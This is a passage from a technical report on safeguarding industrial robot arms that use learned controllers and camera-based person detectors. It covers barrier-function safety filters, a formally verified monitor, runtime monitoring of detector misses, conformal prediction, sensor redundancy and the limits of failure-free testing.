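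### Correcting each command

A safety filter leaves the policy in charge and corrects its commands. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. The simplest case has the robot and the worker approaching each other along a line. If $d$ is the distance between them and $d_{min}$ the smallest permitted distance, then

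$$h = d - d_{min}$$

The robot approaches at speed $v_r$ and the worker at speed $v_h$, so $h$ changes at the rate $-(v_r + v_h)$. The filter requires that

$$\dot{h} \geq -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the remaining gap may close. Each time the gap halves, the permitted closing speed halves too, so the distance can approach $d_{min}$ but never fall below it. Inserting the speeds gives the limit for the robot:

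$$v_r \leq \gamma(d - d_{min}) - v_h$$

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 4 per second, $d_{min}$ is 0.5 m, the worker walks at 1.6 m/s and the policy requests 1.0 m/s:

| Distance | Highest permitted robot speed | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 m | 1.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s, unchanged |
| 1.15 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s, unchanged |
| 1.00 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.90 m | 0 m/s | standstill |
| 0.70 m | −0.8 m/s | retreat at 0.8 m/s |

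Now suppose the detector reports 1.0 m when the true distance is 0.7 m. The filter lets the arm approach at 0.4 m/s when it should be retreating at 0.8 m/s. Each 0.10 m of error shifts the limit by 0.4 m/s. If the detector misses the worker completely, the filter receives no distance and the arm moves at the full 1.0 m/s.

A real filter has to handle many distances at once, and a heavy arm can't change speed instantly. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. They track 18 points on the person's body and pair them with points on the arm. For each pair, they predict how close the two points would come if the arm reacted after 0.15 s and then braked at 2.5 m/s², while the person kept accelerating at the current rate. Their $h$ is this predicted distance minus a 0.25 m margin. Every 2 ms, a solver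 looks for the command closest to the planned motion that satisfies the condition for every pair. If no such command exists, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

The researchers compared two versions with a conventional speed limit that assumes the person walks at a constant speed. In simulation, each controller repeated a pick-and-place path for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, alongside the same recorded human movements:

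| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Filter free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Filter that slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

The filter that could leave the path was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swerved into the operator's workspace. In the gearbox cell, a swerve with a steel gear in the gripper could be a new hazard. Staying near the path reduced the average deviation from 38 mm to 14 mm. The gain over the conventional limit is probably smaller than it appears from the lap counts because, judging by the other filter's figures, an arm that averaged 15% of normal speed should have completed about 146 laps, not 41.

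Tests on a real arm were less reassuring, because $h$ was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that $h$ had fallen faster than the arm could reverse, and they suggest a larger margin. Their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety therefore applies to the model, and to the real arm only while the model's assumptions hold.

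The arm in these tests followed a planned path, not a learned policy. In principle this makes no difference, because the filter treats every command alike, but a policy that keeps pushing towards the worker would hold the arm at the safety boundary, where measurement errors matter most. Jäger and colleagues also warn that filters can cause chattering, in which the command flips rapidly back and forth.

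### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

The safety layer is software too and may contain mistakes. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) aims to exclude them from the decision logic with a safety monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The proofs are about the same code that runs as the monitor, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches a model.

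The monitor assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own action: safe (continue), warning (reduce speed), danger (protective stop) and emergency (emergency stop). The distance to the person sets the starting level. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning, and excessive contact force raises it to at least danger. An emergency signal overrides everything else.

Lean checked several properties for every possible input. The monitor never chooses an action that its safety rules forbid, and the same input always leads to the same action. The robot continues without restriction only when the level is safe. Among the permitted actions, the monitor always picks the mildest. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven example states, with the expected results:

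| State | Situation | Risk level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | No person present | Safe | Continue |
| S2 | Person at a safe distance | Safe | Continue |
| S3 | Person within the warning distance | Warning | Reduce speed |
| S4 | Person at a safe distance, robot too fast | Warning | Reduce speed |
| S5 | Person within the stop distance | Danger | Protective stop |
| S6 | Person at a safe distance, excessive force | Danger | Protective stop |
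| S7 | Emergency signal | Emergency | Emergency stop |

The proofs do not cover how sensor data reach the monitor. If the detector in the gearbox cell misses the worker, the monitor receives the same input as in S1 and lets the arm continue without violating any of its theorems. The proofs also take the distance thresholds as given. If an integrator enters 0.16 m instead of 1.16 m, every theorem still holds. Rashid leaves it to each application to validate these values. The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, so it cannot react when a person suddenly disappears from the data.

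Rashid had not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors. Thorough testing might have found the same mistakes in a decision rule this short. Proofs of this kind would probably be more useful for longer code, such as the filter by Parma and colleagues.

### The cost of needless stops

Thumm and colleagues estimated how much output a cautious safety layer can cost. They recorded six people doing five tasks in the arm's workspace, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how much of its planned path the arm would have completed under different protective measures:

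| Protective measure | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, which permits contact at low energy | 92.6% |

The 6.8% is close to the worst case for a fixed zone, because the participants worked right beside the arm throughout. A worker who only visits the gearbox arm occasionally would stop it far less. The participants also moved around a stationary robot, but a later trial with a moving one gave similar results (93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last moment).

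The improvement from 6.8% to 59.2% requires continuously measuring the position of the person's body, whereas a simple scanner can enforce the fixed zone. The further rise to 92.6% comes from accepting contact. Reducing stops therefore requires relying on better perception or on contact limits.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes a factory trial in which two arms with learned controllers inserted and soldered cables in 108 motors over 5 hours and 10 minutes, without a fence. The robot maker Neuromeka, which ran the trial, replayed sensor recordings from ten motors to compare safety measures. Stopping whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table increased production time by 23%. Using a neural network to estimate which parts of the space were occupied reduced the increase to 9%. Neuromeka suggests that 3D information allows tighter safety zones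 and so fewer unnecessary stops.

The difference is about 22 seconds for a motor that takes 159 seconds. However, Neuromeka recovered that time by putting a learned network inside the safety function, where it triggers the protective stop. The company calls the network a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

### Hazards that a distance or speed limit misses

Distance and speed do not reveal what the gripper is holding. The final draft of ISO 10218-2 has a reduced-speed mode that permits contact with blunt shapes at up to 0.25 m/s. A sharp shape can injure a clamped body part at a much lower energy. For a clamped hand, Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 0.49 J for a blunt surface, taken from the ISO draft, but only 0.02 J for an edge, taken from an earlier study of skin damage. At one contact point, their arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which at 0.25 m/s gives

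$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4.26 \times 0.25^2 = 0.13\ \text{J}$$

This is well below the blunt limit but more than six times the limit for an edge. To stay under 0.02 J, the arm would have to slow to about 0.10 m/s. SARA shield can apply the stricter limit, but only if someone has specified the expected shape in advance. If a learned policy can pick up either a smooth housing or a gear with freshly cut teeth, the integrator has to assume the robot is always holding the gear.

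For the factory trial, Neuromeka calculated a peak contact energy of 0.295 J and compared it with limits for blunt contact, although one of the arms carried a soldering iron. Even for blunt contact, the energy was 2.7 times the limit for the face. The company considered contact with the face unlikely because the arms stay below 1.2 m, but a worker bending over the table could bring their face that low.

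A protective stop also cannot stop a gear that is already falling. A gear dropped from 1 m lands after 0.45 s at 4.4 m/s, even if the arm is at rest. A conventional rule can reduce this risk, such as by letting the gripper open only when the arm is above the fixture. But the integrator has to foresee the hazard, and some hazards are hard to write rules for.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports an experiment with a bag that spills its contents when a robot lifts it. Without a filter, the robot always spilled them. A filter trained to recognise the danger from sensor data removed the upward motion and let the robot slide the bag along the table. A similar filter might detect a badly gripped gear, but it would also be learned, so engineers would have to assure the filter instead of the policy.

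### Trials with vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because one model can attempt many tasks, an integrator can't list its movements in advance. A model that misreads an instruction or detects an object that isn't there could send the arm into a worker's space. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) argues that the key question for industry is whether safety-certified control layers can constrain such a model's decisions.

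Researchers have begun to put safety filters around these models. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists filters that prevent collisions and one for semantic constraints, which concern what an object is as well as where it is. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a filter around the model π0.5. At the start of each run, software names the hazardous object, finds it in the camera images and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A control barrier function keeps this ellipsoid apart from five others that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter takes about 2 ms per command, so it can check every command even though the model takes 177 ms or more to produce a batch of ten.

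In simulations that mostly involved moving hazards, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share that completed the task without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. In physical tests, a small robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

These are clear improvements, but a 27% collision rate is far too high for a safety function. Agarwal explains that the mathematical guarantee requires a stationary hazard and exact positions, while the real system estimates positions from images and updates them only every fifth control step, or every 0.25 s. The simulated hazards moved at 50 mm/s, or about 12 mm between updates, whereas a walking worker would cover 0.40 m in the same time.

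Another weakness is that the filter does not constrain the model in the hardest cases. When the filter finds no safe command, the robot carries out the model's original command, whereas the arm used by Parma and colleagues would brake.

Neuromeka also trained π0.5 for its motor-assembly tasks. With the same small amount of data, π0.5 succeeded less often than the company's purpose-built controllers, whose success rates exceeded 99% on each task. Changing the written instruction did not change π0.5's behaviour. The factory run used the purpose-built controllers for grasping, insertion and soldering. The remaining movements used fixed programs, which engineers could check in advance.

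## How can a learned person detector be monitored while it runs?

A safety layer cannot protect a worker whose position it does not receive. If the gearbox cell relies on the learned detector for that position, with no scanner as a backup, the integrator can add a runtime monitor, which checks the detector during operation and triggers a safe reaction when a check fails. Unlike monitors of distance, speed and force, which check the arm, this monitor has to notice a wrong detector output, usually without the right one for comparison.

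At the 20 entries an hour assumed earlier, if the detector misses one entry in 1,000, the monitor has to catch all but one in 20,000 of those misses to match the rate for level d. The monitor also has to be fast, because any delay lengthens the separation distance.

### Checking the conditions and the image

The simplest monitors check whether the detector is within its operating conditions, meaning the stated range of people, clothing, lighting, objects and tasks it is meant to handle. A rule might stop the arm when the light falls below the tested level. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers can verify and certify such rules.

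*Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor of this kind for a Renault factory, where a learned classifier judges photographs of welds. Developers degraded images until the classifier's performance dropped sharply, and set limits for brightness and blur accordingly. LNE, a French testing laboratory, then tried the monitor on 11,000 images. It flagged 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded ones but also raised many false alarms. LNE counted degraded images, not wrong verdicts on welds, so the result is little help in estimating how many of the classifier's errors the monitor would catch.

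Rules that check conditions such as lighting will not flag a worker who crouches in good light. Out-of-distribution detection looks more broadly for inputs unlike the data on which a component was trained and tested. Some methods measure general properties of the image, and others compare the network's internal signals with those recorded during training. In principle, they can react to unfamiliar work clothes even if no rule covers them.

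Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating conditions. Another flagged images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The third compared the network's internal signals with those from correct detections. The network was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 test images. These percentages follow from the published results:

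| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 21% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% |
| Internal signals | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns. The first two monitors did barely better than that, and only the check on internal signals did clearly better. Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected so many good images that the error rate among the accepted ones fell only from 20% to 18%.

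The ranking changed when the researchers corrupted the images. Under heavy noise, the network failed on 82% of images and the image-property monitor rejected all of them, while the check on internal signals caught only 6% of the errors. Under the mildest noise, the image-property monitor still rejected nearly every image, although the network was right 68% of the time. The image-property monitor seems useful for noticing a failing camera, but not for noticing when the detector misses someone in an ordinary-looking image.

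### Predicting a missed person

Because a detector can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) predicts violations of the safety condition directly, in this case collisions of race cars. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) similarly predicts when a detector will miss people, using a monitor trained on images labelled by whether a detector had found everyone in them. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose image model, and raises an alarm when the two diverge.

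On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three standard out-of-distribution methods reached only 65.1% to 65.5%. In rain, snow and fog, the new monitor raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%.

This is the most promising of the camera-only monitors, but the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the images it accepted. A worker close to the arm is probably easier to detect than a small figure in a holiday photograph, but the difference is hardly large enough to lower the miss rate to one in 20,000.

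False alarms are also a problem. With a 5% false alarm rate, a camera that takes 25 images a second would produce more than one false alarm per second, although they would tend to come in clusters. To average one an hour, the rate would have to be one in 90,000 images. Running DINO also takes time, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some of the images. Checking every fifth image could delay an alarm by 0.16 s, during which the separation in the gearbox cell could shrink by 0.42 m.

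Monitors can also be ineffective. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compared several monitors for a driving system and found that two were no better than a random monitor.

### Uncertainty estimates and their calibration

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each detection. The scores are calibrated if, for instance, 90% of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Calibration helps with doubtful detections, but a person the detector misses completely has no score.

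Low confidence also does not reliably indicate danger. In multi-robot tests, *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that confidence explained 9% of the variation in a risk score, while distance explained 37%. Confidence tended to be higher when the risk was higher, so a safety margin that shrank as confidence rose would have been smallest around the closest and most safety-critical class of objects.

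Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run several separately trained networks and measure how much they disagree. This takes extra computing time, and the networks may all miss the same crouching worker.

The most relevant robot experiment comes from the group that developed SARA shield, which lets an arm move only when a verified stop is available. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shield's assumed human movements with learned predictions. The software uses two seconds of camera images to predict where 13 of a person's joints will be during the next 0.4 s and how uncertain each position is. The researchers wanted each predicted region to contain its joint 99.99% of the time. When they used the network's own uncertainty estimates without correction, the joint was outside its region in 0.68% of cases,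 68 times the intended rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects this by using measured errors. Thumm and colleagues did so in four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ recorded examples that played no part in training and for which the true positions are known.
2. For each example, divide the actual error by the uncertainty that the network predicted.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\epsilon)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted share of misses. Call it $\alpha$.
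4. In operation, draw a sphere around each predicted joint, with a radius of $\alpha$ times the predicted uncertainty.

The true position $y$ then lies in the sphere $S$ with a guaranteed probability:

$$P(y \in S) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

The guarantee holds for any network, because a poor one gets larger spheres. It assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning every order of the $n+1$ examples is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 examples and a permitted miss rate of 1%, $\alpha$ is the 990th smallest score. A guarantee of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 examples.

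To estimate how often a wrong prediction would lead to contact, the researchers replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. They compared their regions with ones based on ISO 13855, in which a person can move at 2.0 m/s in any direction:

| Predicted region | Joint outside region | Median volume | Dangerous failures per million hours (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
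| ISO 13855 speed | 0.0005% | 0.686 m³ | 0.16 |
| Conformal, all joints and times together | 0.0001% | 0.413 m³ | 0.02 |
| Conformal, each joint and time separately | 0.016% | 0.090 m³ | 0.95 |
| Network's own uncertainty | 0.68% | 0.011 m³ | 16,100 |

Thumm and colleagues emphasise the third version, whose regions are 7.6 times smaller than the ISO ones and whose failure rate is just below the limit for level d. However, that rate assumes that a person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the gearbox worker spent 10 minutes there, the rate would rise about fourfold. The second version looks like the better candidate for a safety function because its bound is 50 times lower and its median region is still smaller than the ISO one, although its largest regions are bigger and would cause more stops.

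Exchangeability is hard to justify in a factory, where new clothes or a rearranged bench can break it, and the guarantee includes no way to detect this. Even in this experiment, the joints were outside their regions in 0.016% of cases instead of the intended 0.01%, possibly because the calibration data came from one person and the test data from another. Successive images of a movement also resemble each other, so 10,000 images contain far less information than 10,000 separate movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses this by calibrating on complete runs instead of single moments. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the regions could fail every time on a posture that appears once in 10,000 examples without violating it.

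A guarantee for a person detector most needs to count the people it fails to detect. The regions in the robot experiment do not cover them, because Thumm and colleagues assume that one person is present throughout and defer the case of people entering or leaving to later work. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), by Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, extended conformal methods to object detectors. But as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, a guarantee about the positions of detected objects ignores missed ones. To include them, developers can calibrate the confidence threshold, lowering it until the detector misses few enough objects in the calibration data. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) applies the same idea to the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm. A lower threshold usually means more false alarms,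 and the guaranteed miss rate again depends on exchangeability.

Thumm and colleagues therefore added an out-of-distribution monitor. It distinguished images of people from images of tigers very well, but it removed only 2 of the 436 prediction failures and did not improve the estimated failure rate. Monitoring took about 45 ms of the median total of 66 ms. In the gearbox cell, that time alone would add 0.12 m to the separation distance.

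### Consistency over time

A monitor can check whether consecutive detections are physically consistent. If the detector reports a worker 1.5 m from the arm and finds nobody in the next image, 0.04 s later, the worker has moved at most about 0.08 m. The monitor can keep the last known position, expand the region around it at 2.0 m/s, and stop the arm if that region gets too close before the detector finds the worker again. It would have to accept a disappearance only where people can leave the camera's view. A consistency check would probably also have raised an alarm before the Uber crash in Arizona, because the software's classification of the pedestrian kept changing.

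The monitor cannot catch a worker whom the detector misses from the moment of entry, because no earlier detection contradicts the report that no one is there. A false detection may also leave the monitor with a record of a person who was never there.

Kaakai and Raffi propose combining checks on the current output with checks on the recent past and on trends into the near future. They argue that a well-designed system tolerates a single wrong output, so lasting failures deserve the most attention. At publication, they had results only for the checks on current images.

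Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "a person who has entered remains present until they leave". This is straightforward when the system tracks positions. Some learned systems pass on only internal representations, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines temporal rules for these representations too, but warns that two similar representations may come from situations that a rule needs to distinguish.

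The Austrian research organisation JOANNEUM RESEARCH also worked on formal monitoring, in a project that ran from January 2022 to December 2024. Its *RunRoc* describes monitoring a robot's behaviour with a combination of formal methods and adaptive learning. The project aimed to demonstrate physical safety while still allowing modern AI methods in the robot's control. The description covers the project's aims and a monitoring interface but gives no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

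### Comparison with a different sensor

All these monitors depend on the same camera, or at least on the detector's earlier reports. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their single-channel system cannot by itself meet Category 3 of ISO 13849-1, which requires that a single fault not disable the safety function. A second sensor can provide another channel and detect a worker whom the detector never reported.

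How much it helps depends on whether the two sensors fail together. Suppose the detector misses one entry in 1,000 and a laser scanner misses one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same entry with probability

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose that 5% of the scanner's misses have a cause that also blinds the detector, such as oil mist on both lenses. These alone produce five joint misses per million entries:

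$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The scanner's other misses add about 0.1 per million by coincidence, for a total of 5.1, about 50 times the rate if the sensors failed independently. At 20 entries an hour, the sensors would jointly miss someone about every 9,800 hours instead of every 500,000. A detector ten times better would reduce the total from 5.1 to 5.0 per million, while removing half of the shared causes would nearly halve it. The total therefore depends far more on the 5%, which is an assumption, than on the detector's accuracy.

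Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes one by one. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts car sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. Most can also occur in the gearbox cell. Both sensors might share a power supply, or a stack of crates might block both views. If both sensors hang from the same frame and a forklift knocks it, both will report the worker in the wrong place, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

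Different kinds of sensor share fewer causes of failure. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that produce false radar reflections, and neither problem affects the other sensor. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. The software matters too. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes detecting people near a farm robot with a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), but advises against using similar neural networks for both. Its lidar channel instead detects high-visibility vests and any object in a given volume, using algorithms simple enough for a microcontroller.

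The integrator still has to decide what the robot does when the sensors disagree. If the scanner reports an object and the detector reports no person, the object may be a trolley or a missed worker. Ignoring the scanner in this case would defeat its purpose, which is to protect workers the detector misses. A safety function therefore has to follow the scanner, at least until other independent evidence shows that the object is not a person, even though this brings back the stops for trolleys that the detector was supposed to avoid.

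### Deriving the monitors from the safety argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the system's safety argument to decide what to monitor. They go through its claims, assumptions and evidence, and ask which foreseeable event during operation would defeat each one. A specific doubt that would break a step of the argument if true is called a defeater. For each defeater, they state what evidence would reveal it, what to monitor, how to judge the result, and what value triggers a response. Engineers who choose monitors based on the available signals might leave an important assumption unchecked.

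The example is a self-driving car whose safety argument relies on tests of its object detector. One trigger is a fleet-wide rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing. Because the detector comfortably exceeded the requirement in testing, this trigger gives a warning before the requirement is violated. Other triggers are an unapproved software version and a camera that nobody has calibrated for six months.

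Applied to the gearbox cell, with a scanner added for comparison, the method might give these requirements:

| Assumption in the safety argument | What to monitor | Trigger | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive within 0.25 s | Age of the latest report | More than 0.25 s | Protective stop |
| Images resemble those in the tests | Brightness and blur | Outside the tested range | Protective stop, then inspect lamps and lens |
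| Position error stays below 0.15 m | Fixed marks on the floor | Measured shift uses up the allowance | Protective stop, then recalibrate |
| Misses are no more frequent than in the tests | Confirmed entries that only the scanner reported | 10% above the tested rate | Reduce speed and investigate |
| The approved detector is running | Checksum of the weights | Any difference | Prevent start |

The miss rate takes much longer to check than the others. At one miss every 50 hours, distinguishing a 10% increase from chance would take roughly 20,000 hours of operation in a single cell. A manufacturer with many similar cells could pool their results, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy can with a fleet of cars. The comparison also cannot reveal entries that both sensors missed.

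### Reacting to an alarm

When an alarm casts doubt on the worker's position, the arm must behave as if the worker could be anywhere the sensors cannot rule out. The simplest reaction is a protective stop. If an independent scanner is still working, the arm can instead rely on the scanner's fixed protective field of 1.16 m and keep moving while that field is clear. Slowing down is enough only if contact at the lower speed is safe, which is doubtful with a steel gear in the gripper.

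Thumm and colleagues chose a milder response. When their monitor rejects an estimated pose, the software uses the one it predicted earlier. This caused 24% fewer interruptions than discarding every prediction that involves a rejected pose. They concede that their coverage guarantee was not calibrated for reused predictions, so the arm keeps working when the evidence for its safety is weakest. Waiting for several alarms in a row would also prevent needless stops, but waiting for three images instead of one delays the response by 0.08 s and uses up 0.21 m of separation.

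For slow triggers such as a rising miss rate, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call for assessing which claims in the safety argument are affected. The operator then either documents why the trigger does not undermine those claims or restricts use, for example by lowering the speed, until engineers have fixed the problem.

### Assuring the monitor itself

A safety argument that relies on a monitor must also account for the monitor's own failures. Kaakai and Raffi report two design principles from the French research programme Confiance.ai: a monitor should not share a dangerous failure mode with the component it checks, and it should not itself create an unacceptable risk.

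The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues does not fit the first principle well, because it uses the same camera image as the detector and the detector's internal signals. It is also a trained network, so its developers must show that its own training data were adequate. A rule that checks the age of the latest report is far easier to verify, though it catches far fewer faults. Machine-checked proofs like Rashid's would cover only the monitor's decision logic.

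Engineers can test a monitor by creating faults on purpose. Possenti and colleagues published software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. It labels every affected frame, so a tester can see which faults a monitor catches and how quickly. During production, the cell could also feed the monitor a known bad image at intervals and stop the arm if no alarm follows.

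The second principle is that the integrator has to include the monitor's stop in the risk assessment, because stopping the arm can itself be dangerous. If a false alarm stops the arm abruptly, a badly gripped gear may fall. If the arm stops while it is pressing a bearing into the housing, it may hold a trapped hand in place, so the integrator also has to give the worker a way to get free.

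## How much can testing before use show?

Runtime monitors catch only some of a detector's misses, so the integrator also needs to know before production starts how often the detector misses people. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that there may be no effective measure against such errors during operation, which makes the work before release more important. Tests can support a modest claim about the detector, but they cannot realistically show that the detector alone meets performance level d.

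### Data in place of a specification

For a learned detector, examples largely replace a written specification. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) works through the consequences for a cell much like the gearbox cell. In the paper's cell, cameras watch the area around an arm, which has to stop for people but not for driverless vehicles carrying goods. The researchers work at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute that is also prototyping a camera-based alternative to light barriers in the *PROTECT* project. They took their development cycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles, because they found no machinery standard that explains how to develop a learned safety function.

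They first wrote down the operating conditions: the environment (such as light, dust and temperature), everything that moves, and the layout of the hall, including whatever might block the view. Each entry has limits, which for a person's movement are the usual walking and reaching speeds and an acceleration of up to 2.0 m/s². Developers then know what to record, testers know what to try, and reviewers can see what is missing, such as a worker who runs.

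Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as gloves, crouching or dim light, give 1,024 combinations. Rueß and Burton describe an approximation that needs fewer tests because it covers combinations of only a few attributes at a time. For pairs, there are 180 combinations to cover, and each recording covers 45 of them. Testing only pairs may miss a failure that needs three attributes at once, such as a crouching worker in dark clothes behind a crate. Rueß and Burton also warn against using coverage measures from ordinary software testing. A single test can satisfy "neuron coverage", which counts how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests activate.

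The data need checking too. Kurzidem and colleagues warn about accidental patterns, such as all the good examples coming from daytime and all the bad ones from night. Labels in the test data matter just as much, because if whoever labels an image overlooks a half-hidden worker, the detector can overlook the same worker without the test counting a miss.

Test data also have to stay separate from training data, and splitting the images at random does not achieve this. Two images taken 0.04 s apart are almost identical, so if one is in each set, the test mostly measures what the component has memorized. It is better to split by recording, and ideally by person and day. The Fraunhofer team kept adding difficult cases to its test set and used the set repeatedly to compare algorithms. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the winning algorithm will tend to look better than it is. For the final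 estimate, the integrator needs recordings that nobody has used before.

### Measuring the dangerous errors

Developers often summarise a detector's quality as mean average precision, a single score that combines correct detections and false alarms. Kurzidem and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because a detector can score highly and still miss the same kind of person every time.

With the learned detector, the gearbox cell's separation distance of 1.65 m assumes that reports arrive within 0.25 s and that position errors stay below 0.15 m. Testers therefore need the largest delay and the largest position error, along with the number of missed people. Averages are of little use. If most reports take 0.15 s but one in a hundred takes 0.60 s, the slow report exceeds the limit by 0.35 s, during which the worker and the arm can come 0.91 m closer.

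In the Fraunhofer test, the detector missed 1,897 (25%) of the 7,532 people labelled in 2,520 images. The researchers had deliberately included hard cases, so the rate in ordinary production would probably be lower. They identified three kinds of difficult situation: people hidden by something such as a box they were carrying, people in unusual poses, and people whose clothing, such as a fire-protection suit, changed their appearance.

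They then calculated how many images in a row the system would have to combine to meet performance level b, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures as level d. If each image has a 25% chance of a miss, nine consecutive misses have a probability of

$$0.2518^9 \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}$$

This is below the limit of 10⁻⁵ for level b. However, Kurzidem and colleagues point out that the calculation requires statistically independent images. This is unrealistic in their own example, because a person bending down to tie a shoe looks much the same in all nine images.

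The comparison also mixes units, because the limit is per hour and the result is per group of nine images. At 25 images a second, an hour contains 10,000 such groups. With someone constantly in view, a whole group would be missed about every 25 hours even if misses were independent. Combining nine images can also delay the stop by 0.32 s, which requires another 0.83 m of separation in the gearbox cell. The team's other remedies, more cameras and a conventional motion detector, seem more promising, although a motion detector may miss a worker who is still.

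### What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose testers want to show with 95% confidence that the detector causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. They can run it for a period fixed in advance and accept it only if nothing goes wrong. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as a well-established technique in mechanical and electrical engineering. If failures occur at random with a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95% confidence, a detector exactly at the limit should have only a 5% chance of passing, so

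$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3 \text{ million hours}$$

One cell would have to run for 342 years without a failure.

Counting entries instead of hours does not help. At 20 entries an hour, the target allows 5 misses per 100 million entries if every miss counts as dangerous. By the same formula, a test would need about 60 million failure-free entries. A tester who walked into the cell every ten seconds, day and night, would need 19 years. A single miss would raise the total to about 95 million entries. If the integrator could prove that only one miss in ten is dangerous, because the arm is usually elsewhere, 6 million entries would be enough, but that is still impractical.

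Smaller tests support weaker claims:

| Entries without a miss | Miss rate shown with 95% confidence | Equivalent at 20 entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | One miss every 5 hours |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | One miss every 50 hours |
| 60,000 | Below 1 in 20,000 | One miss every 1,000 hours |
| 60 million | Below 1 in 20 million | One miss every million hours |

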